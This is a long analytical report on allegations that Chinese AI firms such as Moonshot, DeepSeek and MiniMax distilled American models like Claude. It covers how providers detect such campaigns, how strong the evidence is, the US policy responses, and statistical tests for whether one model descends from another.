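Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence". It relied on internet addresses, request metadata (such as the account and time) and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans.

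Tracing an account to a particular researcher would be strong evidence, if Anthropic traced it correctly. But its post contains no logs or account records, and the one sample prompt is an approximation. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", yet the public received only a description of the evidence. Other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities received technical indicators, so they could check at least part of the accusations. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the full logs, since they could expose innocent customers and show distillers how they were detected.

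The counts also don't show how much of the traffic was distillation. Anthropic says that resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, but does not explain how it separated the two. Some of the companies' engineers may have been using Claude to write code. Anthropic's logs only cover the answers that left its servers, so they can't show which ones a rival put into a training set.

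Anthropic has an interest in reporting a large number, because it competes with the companies it accused and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are interested parties and produced their own figures.

In June Anthropic made a larger accusation. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic blamed the Chinese technology company Alibaba for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 a day for each account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

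### How a provider detects distillation

Since each account can look ordinary, a provider has to look for patterns across many of them. CNAS sorts the available clues into four kinds:

- Prompt signals come from what the customer asks for, such as full reasoning, graded answers or large amounts of training material.
- Identity signals come from the account, including its age, email address, payment card and billing address.
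- Network signals show where a request comes from, and whether that fits the address the customer gave.
- Behavioural signals appear over time. Examples are very high volume, the same template arriving from many accounts, or a sudden move to a new model on its release.

No single piece of this evidence proves much alone. Anthropic's sample prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might want. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, it also saw accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

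The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that every distillation method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge. A company testing its own customer-service software, for example, might send thousands of nearly identical prompts, as a dishonest user might. A provider that blocks accounts based on prompts alone will block some customers like this one.

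Distillers can hide most clues other than the prompt by going through intermediaries, which send requests under different identities and from different places and mix them with ordinary traffic. The provider running the model can still see each prompt, because the model has to read it to answer, but may be unable to connect it with the rest of the campaign.

Part of the difficulty is that several companies can sell access to the same model. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, not Anthropic. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. Other services route requests to whichever model is cheapest or best for the task, and may replace the customer's identity with their own.

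Suppose a distiller wants 900,000 answers from one OpenAI model and divides its requests equally between OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Each company sees 300,000 requests, spread over many accounts. OpenAI might recognise the pattern if it could see all the requests, but it sees only those sent to it directly. If the distiller also uses Claude and Google's models, even a complete record of the requests to OpenAI's model would cover only part of the campaign.

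Sharing information about copying attempts would help, but CNAS says American companies are unsure whether competition law and the Stored Communications Act, a privacy statute, allow it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nevertheless began doing so through the Frontier Model Forum in April, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

CNAS wants a wider forum where companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, so that they can find matches without showing each other the text. Technology companies already exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos. The forum would need hashes that also match near-copies, because distillers could evade an ordinary hash by changing a word.

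### The White House and Kimi K3

The US government adopted the accusation on 23 April 2026, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

The dispute became much more specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to The Insider, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, making it the largest open-weight language model so far. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, though it trailed the two companies' best models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also several times cheaper to use than its American competitors.

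Users soon circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis showing that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This was the most open evidence in the affair, because anyone with access to K3 could repeat the test. It suggests that K3 learned from text Claude had written, though K3 could have learned the name from Claude answers that people had posted online. The screenshot also can't show whether Moonshot used Fable or an older Claude model, or whether it used false accounts.

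Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a Fox Business interview, which MeriTalk dates to 21 July. He said the government was "finding watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models", according to a Reuters report that The Standard published as *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*.

In the technical sense, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into a model's outputs so that it can recognise them later. Finding one in a Chinese model would be better evidence than the model giving the wrong name, because a watermark is much less likely to appear by chance. But in the remark that Reuters quoted, Bessent did not name a model, a provider or a test, so his claim adds little to the evidence. He may have been using the word loosely, to mean any trace of an American model.

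The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for this that let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. The Insider reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and of using such chips in Thailand.

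A provider's logs might show Moonshot switching between access methods. They would not normally show a platform inside the company, so Kratsios was presumably relying on intelligence or on someone who knew Moonshot's systems. Such a source could justify more confidence than the logs alone, but outsiders could not judge it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3.

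OpenAI was more cautious than the White House, even though it had strong reason to complain. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had distilled GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His statement doesn't contradict Kratsios, whose accusation concerned Anthropic's model.

### The Chinese government's reply

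On 27 July, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and any legal basis, according to a translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry called the threat of sanctions "hegemonic behavior" and promised to take all necessary measures to defend Chinese interests.

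The ministry also argued that Chinese companies had released their models very soon after the leading American ones, and that some Chinese models already had world-leading abilities. It evidently thought that copying could not explain this. The timing argument has some force, since nobody can collect a model's answers before getting access to it. But MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day, and a developer can add distilled answers late in training. A short interval would limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable, but it would not rule out distillation.

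The ministry's other main charge was a double standard. It said it understood that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models to develop and train their own. It added that large multinationals regard distillation as a common technique, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

The ministry did not name any of the American distillers or say how it knew about them. The claim is quite plausible, since Chinese developers publish many models as open weights, but it is a weak answer to the accusation. The Frontier Model Forum counts distilling an open model with a permissive licence as authorised, whereas Anthropic says it never gave permission to distil its models. The ministry could have made a stronger charge by citing the pirated books over which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

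There is also some tension between denying that Chinese companies distilled American models and defending distillation as something everyone does. Both claims can be true, but the defense would be unnecessary if the denial were convincing.

Chinese officials seem to have been less combative in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no specific promises, but said it was open to acting against real theft. Reuters first reported the exchange in November, and the account of the Chinese position came from an American official.

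### The September advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting text from American models. Anthropic had already accused the first four. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes, often words or parts of words) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

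The advisory is more specific than Kratsios's post. It lists the American models each company targeted and describes how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Each accused company can therefore respond to particular claims, and each American provider can check the claims against its own logs. Other readers would need those logs to verify the claims. If the agencies relied mainly on the providers' logs, the advisory repeats the providers' accusations without independently confirming them.

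The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they inferred this from the scale of the activity. But scale shows how much a company wanted the answers, and only indirectly how much those answers improved its models.

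The agencies also thought it likely that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns. This is a much weaker claim than saying that it directed or controlled them. Its knowledge could support diplomatic pressure on Beijing to stop the companies, but would not by itself make the distillation an act of the Chinese state.

### Reuters and the Chinese documents

In November 2026 Reuters published a different kind of evidence, gathered from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times carries the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Many of the documents are public, so others can check whether Reuters understood them correctly. The authors were also describing their own work and had little reason to invent it.

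In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models.

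In a paper from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described a similar method for more complicated work. They had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such tasks itself.

These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at one of the accused companies, trained models on the outputs of American models. They don't show that anyone used thousands of false accounts, and the researchers probably didn't think they were doing something shameful, since they published their methods. Some of this work may still have broken OpenAI's terms of service. The papers describe fairly small projects, mostly with older OpenAI models, and don't establish whether Moonshot distilled Fable for K3.

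Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through manufacturing. A policy package from eight government agencies in January 2026 supports it for industrial uses, but the documents do not tell companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. This suggests that the developers do not regard all distillation as plainly legitimate and that the government is not directing all of it.

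### How much distillation contributed

Anthropic says the rapid progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the others offered a measurement.

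CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1 on worked answers. CNAS concludes that the extracted text would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies.

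That is an overstatement. An equal division would give each company about 8 to 21 times as much text as the R1 dataset, and the companies did not take equal amounts. Applying Lambert's average to each company's exchanges gives these results:

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Estimated tokens | Multiple of the R1 dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
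| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |

On these figures, DeepSeek took less text from Claude than it used to fine-tune R1. The table uses the same average exchange length for all three companies, which is unlikely to be accurate, and leaves out any text they took from other providers or without detection. Moonshot and MiniMax still collected a lot of text by the standards of fine-tuning, if Anthropic's counts are right.

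The number of tokens is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. A long answer to an easy question may teach it nothing new, while a grade only a few tokens long may show it which of its own attempts to imitate. The Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 well-chosen answers were worth collecting, so DeepSeek could have gained a good deal from 150,000.

Experiments would be better evidence. Epoch AI has made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models, and CNAS reports that distillation meaningfully improved the models' scores on particular benchmarks. This supports the claim that distillation works, but it doesn't show how much it added to K3, which Moonshot also built with its own data and methods. Only Moonshot could retrain K3 without the distilled answers and compare the two versions.

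Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could explain this, since a distiller can easily collect worked answers in science and programming. But CNAS acknowledges that a company with limited computing power might produce the same pattern by concentrating on the skills customers pay for.

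CNAS therefore relies partly on indirect evidence. It cites a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. It also notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is relatively small, so developers may have had to get such data elsewhere. Finally, it argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to so much trouble if distillation weren't useful.

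That last argument is fairly persuasive about whether distillation helped, but much less so about how much, because a company would pay for a shortcut that saved it a month as well as one that saved it a year. A rule that limits a penalty to the head start requires an estimate of how long the head start was, and none of the published evidence provides one.

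## What has been withheld from the accused firms so far

By early December 2026, the US government had not publicly penalised any of the six accused companies for distillation. It had mostly made threats and proposals, and the strongest measure it had taken had a different purpose.

| Measure | Stage in early December 2026 | Aimed at distillation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions on the accused companies | Threatened | Yes |
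| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee, not law | Yes |
| Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | Approved by officials, then held back | No |
| Limits on chips rented abroad | In force, with time for existing services to apply | No |
| Closing distillers' accounts | Done by American AI companies | Yes |

### Memorandum NSTM-4 and the warnings to China

The White House memorandum of 23 April (NSTM-4) made an accusation and several promises, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists. Officials would tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help them coordinate, and work with them on better defences. Officials would also "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable.

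None of this took anything away from a distiller. IAPS criticized the memorandum for omitting which legal powers the government would use and for not addressing the advanced chips distillers need to turn extracted answers into a competing model.

A day later, on 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message. Other governments matter because some resellers who supply accounts to distillers work outside both China and the United States.

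American officials raised distillation again at the July talks in Chengdu. Later that month, after Washington threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry promised to respond. The trade-secret rules it drafted in October would give it one way to do so.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced this bill (H.R. 8283) on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. According to IAPS, the original text had the State Department lead the work, but the committee adopted an amendment that gave the job to Commerce, which is why accounts differ on the lead department.

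Huizenga offered an updated text in June as an amendment to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have done at least one of these things:

- got around an access control, such as a block on users in China
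- used false or unauthorised credentials
- broken a term of service that specifically forbids using the model's outputs to train another model.

The last of these would cover a foreign customer who pays its bills and uses its own name. American trade secret law probably does not cover such a customer. Officials could infer the customer's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its queries, or from their focus on particular skills. Anthropic relied on much the same clues. So the government would not have to prove that the answers were used in a particular model.

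The bill covers companies based in China or Russia and any other foreign company that carries out such an attack, so it could apply to a French developer but not a Californian one.

If the bill became law, the government would work to this timetable:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department and other agencies would determine which foreign companies had distilled American models and which had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. They would also look for help from foreign governments.
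2. Within 210 days, Commerce would report to Congress and publish advice on defending models. By the same date, the committee that runs the Entity List would vote on whether to add offenders and the companies they own.
3. Commerce would publish a list of attackers and update its report to Congress every year for three years.

The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze the American property of any company the agencies identified. He would act under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law.

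Read literally, the June text requires a committee vote only on companies identified for attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. The committee would therefore not have to vote on the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, although the president could still impose sanctions over them. Just Security's article describes the vote more broadly, as applying to everyone the agencies identify.

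The article defends leaving sanctions to the president's discretion because, if they were automatic, he could not offer to withhold them in return for a verifiable promise to stop. This is reasonable, but the offer will only work if the Chinese companies believe he would otherwise impose sanctions. They have some reason to doubt it, since the government took more than three years to use its 2022 law against trade-secret theft.

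Other critics want to change what the bill covers. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing law is probably too weak to stop organised distillation, but warns that the bill could discourage legitimate research. IAPS wants the bill to link distillation to trade-secret theft, which would help the government use the 2022 law. The House Select Committee on China prepared a report with tougher proposals, including referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

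The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House had approved its version by early November, but the Senate had not begun floor debate, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 12 November, three House committee chairmen named four export-control bills they wanted in the final text. Huizenga's bill is not on the list given in National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

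In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. If it doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but they also supported the bill in committee, so the change of control won't necessarily end its chances.

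Congress has not settled on a definition of distillation either. A separate bill introduced on 22 October would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to work with the industry to define distillation attacks, and to write voluntary standards for stopping them. The bill sets no separate deadline for those standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

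### Why the government held back the Entity List

One of the six companies, Z.AI, was on the Entity List before any of this began. The Commerce Department listed it, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of officials had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The stated ground for listing DeepSeek was its alleged contribution to China's military and intelligence work (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*), not distillation.

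This is a bad sign for Huizenga's bill, which relies on a vote by the same kind of panel. The officials voted in favour in June, but the listings still did not happen. A law requiring the department to publish a listing after a successful vote would be harder to set aside for diplomatic reasons, but it would also take away the room to bargain, which is valuable according to Just Security's article.

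By 11 May, the Commerce Department had also approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, after the department had approved the sales.

In November the department did add Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six related companies to the list because it suspected them of diverting AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. By then, members of Congress were heavily criticising the department for not acting against Megaspeed sooner.

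Z.AI's experience suggests that listing the other accused companies would not stop distillation. Nearly two years after it was listed, Z.AI was still releasing competitive models, and in September the American agencies accused it of extracting text from American models. The Entity List restricts controlled goods, which do not include Claude's answers.

### Renting chips and querying models

The same gap in export law has let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

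A department rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap for rented chips by regulating the chips themselves. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022. Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid the licence requirement.

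The rule can also apply to chips that have already arrived. If a data-centre operator in Malaysia bought several thousand chips to serve local banks and later decided to rent them to Moonshot, it would need American permission first, even though the chips had not moved. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the department will decide each case separately.

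The administration issued this rule just as President Trump was leaving for China to meet Xi Jinping, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). So the administration was sometimes willing to risk friction with China, although its wish to avoid friction had protected DeepSeek in June. By November the department was under pressure over chip smuggling, while distillation had caused no comparable scandal.

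The same method doesn't work against someone who sends queries to an American model, because the answers can leave the country without anyone exporting the chips that run the model.

The Remote Access Security Act, one of the four bills the House chairmen wanted, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to items already under export control. That would give the limits on rented chips a firmer legal basis. The bill would cover distillation only if the department also treated the American model as a controlled item. But the November rule formally cancelled a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, a control the department had already said it would not enforce.

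The emergency order that CNAS wants would avoid this problem, because emergency sanctions can ban services as well as goods. But the accused companies allegedly get around Anthropic's refusal to sell to them, so a legal ban would do little to stop the queries directly. It would mainly give cloud companies and resellers a stronger reason to find out who their customers are.

### Models trained on smuggled chips

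Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted chips as well as distilling Fable. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies may not export there. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that Moonshot and MiniMax had also used Blackwell chips, but he was not required to prove it. If such claims are true, could the United States treat the resulting models as tainted?

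The most promising rule is General Prohibition Ten of the American export regulations. It forbids people to buy, use, store, finance or service an item subject to the regulations if they know that somebody has broken or is about to break those regulations in connection with it. The rule plainly covers smuggled chips, so a company that knowingly trains on one breaks it, as does a contractor who knowingly repairs one.

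The rule probably doesn't cover a model trained on smuggled chips. A cloud company that runs K3 on its own lawfully bought chips isn't using or servicing the smuggled ones. The prohibition would apply to K3 only if the weights were an item subject to American export law. The Biden-era control could have extended to some models trained abroad on American chips, but the department has cancelled it. That control also exempted published weights, as the export regulations generally do for published technology, and Moonshot has published K3's weights.

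Export law would need to link a model to the chips used to train it, as *TianRui* linked railway wheels to the stolen process used to make them. Someone would then have to decide how far the taint extends to things built from a published model.

The department has been cautious even about the chips. Its 31 May guidance on licences for companies with headquarters in China did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received without the right licence, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) add that this applied to genuine operators who otherwise followed the rules, so it did not excuse smugglers. Since the government let these operators keep using unlicensed chips, it is unlikely to start by banning the models trained on them.

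### What American companies have refused

The accused companies' suppliers have acted faster than the government. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported both statements.

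Closing accounts is a weak measure by itself. CNAS describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says such networks replace closed accounts immediately. Each closure delays the distiller slightly and costs it a little money. It is more effective for a provider to make the answers less useful, for example by hiding the model's reasoning.

Doubts about competition law still limit what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share through the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's article argues that sharing narrow security information would probably be legal, but cautious company lawyers will want to check each case. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the FTC to reassure companies about such sharing, as they did in 2014 for information about cyberattacks.

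Congress followed that 2014 statement with a law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats. The law expires on 11 December 2026, though the House version of the defence bill would extend it to 2035. Congress wrote the law with hackers in mind, and a paying customer's prompts may not count as a cyber threat. The article therefore recommends that Congress add specific protection for sharing information about risks to AI models.

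Meanwhile, CNAS reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to open-weight models from the accused firms DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Cloud companies make money by offering a wide choice of models, so they have less reason than Anthropic to care which developer is ahead. The same company may be blocking Moonshot's accounts on one service while selling Moonshot's model on another.

If these cloud companies dropped the models, customers could still download the weights and run them elsewhere. Large businesses would probably be affected most, because they often prefer to buy from a cloud company they already use. Moonshot might lose more reputation than revenue, since an open licence can let a cloud company host a model without paying for it.

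**Government buyers.** In early 2025, several governments, including those of Australia, Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek's app from official devices. They were worried about data reaching China, so the bans would have applied even if DeepSeek had never used an American model's answers. IAPS wants Huizenga's bill to bar federal agencies from using any model from a company the bill covers, with exceptions for research and national security. This would be a simple form of benefit denial, because the government would only be choosing its own suppliers.

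A ban on private use would be much more disruptive, because many American start-ups have built products on Chinese models. The Just Security article warns that even sanctions on the developers would raise hard questions for these companies, and it recommends licences and time to wind down. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models since the release of K3, and a source at a leading Chinese developer told Nikkei Asia that his industry was worried about restrictions.

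### Early effects on Chinese developers

In late November, Reuters published the first evidence that any of these measures was slowing the accused companies. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on rented chips could delay the model into 2027.

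If that person is right, Z.AI had been relying on distilled answers, and ordinary technical defences did more to deny it an advantage than any sanction has. But this is one anonymous account, and the delay may have another cause. GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Z.AI released on 23 November, and companies often underestimate how long such a jump will take.

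People familiar with Moonshot's plans said that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from design changes and denied that they came from distillation.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that safeguards against distillation and limits on rented chips affect different stages of model development. The safeguards interfere with post-training, so they slow the smaller updates between major releases. The chip limits interfere with pre-training, which a developer needs for a new flagship model.

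Those limits fall most heavily on firms that rely on overseas data centres, whether or not they distilled the most. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on such centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek was the first of the six to be accused of distilling American models, yet it may lose less than a Chinese developer that has never distilled one but rents all its chips in Malaysia.

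## Testing whether one model descends from another

The American limits on rented chips apply to a Chinese developer whether or not it copied anything, but a penalty for copying requires evidence of copying. A provider's account logs show only who collected its model's answers. Outsiders can test a suspect's model for signs that it descends from another if the suspect has published the weights or lets people query the model. They have tried this in two well-known disputes, with quite different results.

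### Llama3-V and Pangu Pro

On 29 May 2024, two Stanford students and a University of Southern California graduate announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. China Daily reported that Chinese internet users soon pointed out its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

Llama3-V and MiniCPM had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai Global. This is weak evidence, because anyone can reuse a published design. Stronger evidence is that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient texts written on strips of bamboo, and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist on the Tsinghua team, said in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that his colleagues had scanned and labelled the slips themselves and never published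 the data. Copied mistakes also exposed TianRui, whose specifications for railway wheels repeated another company's typing errors.

BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a reposted article, says the differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred almost on zero. Adding a little random noise to a copied model would produce this pattern. But the weights of two unrelated models also differ by about zero on average, so the finding is only convincing if the curve is very narrow.

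The students apologised on 3 June for failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), and the team withdrew the model. Because they conceded within a week, no statistical argument was needed.

Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that the model derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei did not concede. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), looked at the "attention" part of each model, which determines how much each word in a text affects the processing of the others. A model has many layers, and the attention part of each layer contains four large tables of weights.

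For each table, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. This gave four curves per model, each with one point for every layer. They then calculated the correlation between each of Pangu's curves and the matching Qwen curve. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two curves rise and fall together exactly. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

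They suspected that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had expanded Qwen into a larger model with a different structure and trained it further. To test whether the curves survive upcycling, they looked at a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly built this way and found that its curves still resembled its parent's.

Huawei's research lab said the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had referenced other open-source code according to the usual standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reusing code is different from reusing weights, so the notice is weak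 evidence that Huawei's model descends from Alibaba's. The analysis HonestAGI had posted on GitHub later disappeared from the site, according to The Decoder.

The 0.927 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method reduces billions of weights to a few short curves, and curves from unrelated models can have similar shapes. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that a measure called PDF gives high scores even to models developed independently, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) identifies PDF as HonestAGI's measure. The correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it doesn't prove that Huawei copied Qwen.

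### The hypothesis of independence

A statistical test of descent starts by assuming that the two models are independent (the null hypothesis), which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. The investigator measures some similarity between the models and calculates a p-value, the probability that independent models would be at least that similar. If the p-value is very small, the investigator rejects the null hypothesis.

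A p-value of 0.01 means that about one in a hundred pairs of unrelated models would give a result at least this suspicious. The chance that the accused is innocent also depends on how common copying is, so it is not necessarily 1%.

A test for descent needs the right null hypothesis. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values, but the usual p-value for a correlation tests the hypothesis that two curves are unrelated. By their figures, the curves of separately developed models are often moderately correlated, so rejecting that hypothesis would not establish descent.

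### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a more rigorous test for cases where the investigator has both models' weights. It defines two models as independent if each began training from its own random weights.

The test relies on the order of the small computing units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. If Firm A shuffled the units in a layer and rearranged the connections to match, its model would give exactly the same answers. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from separate random numbers to have corresponding units in the same positions, but a copied model normally keeps the original order after fine-tuning.

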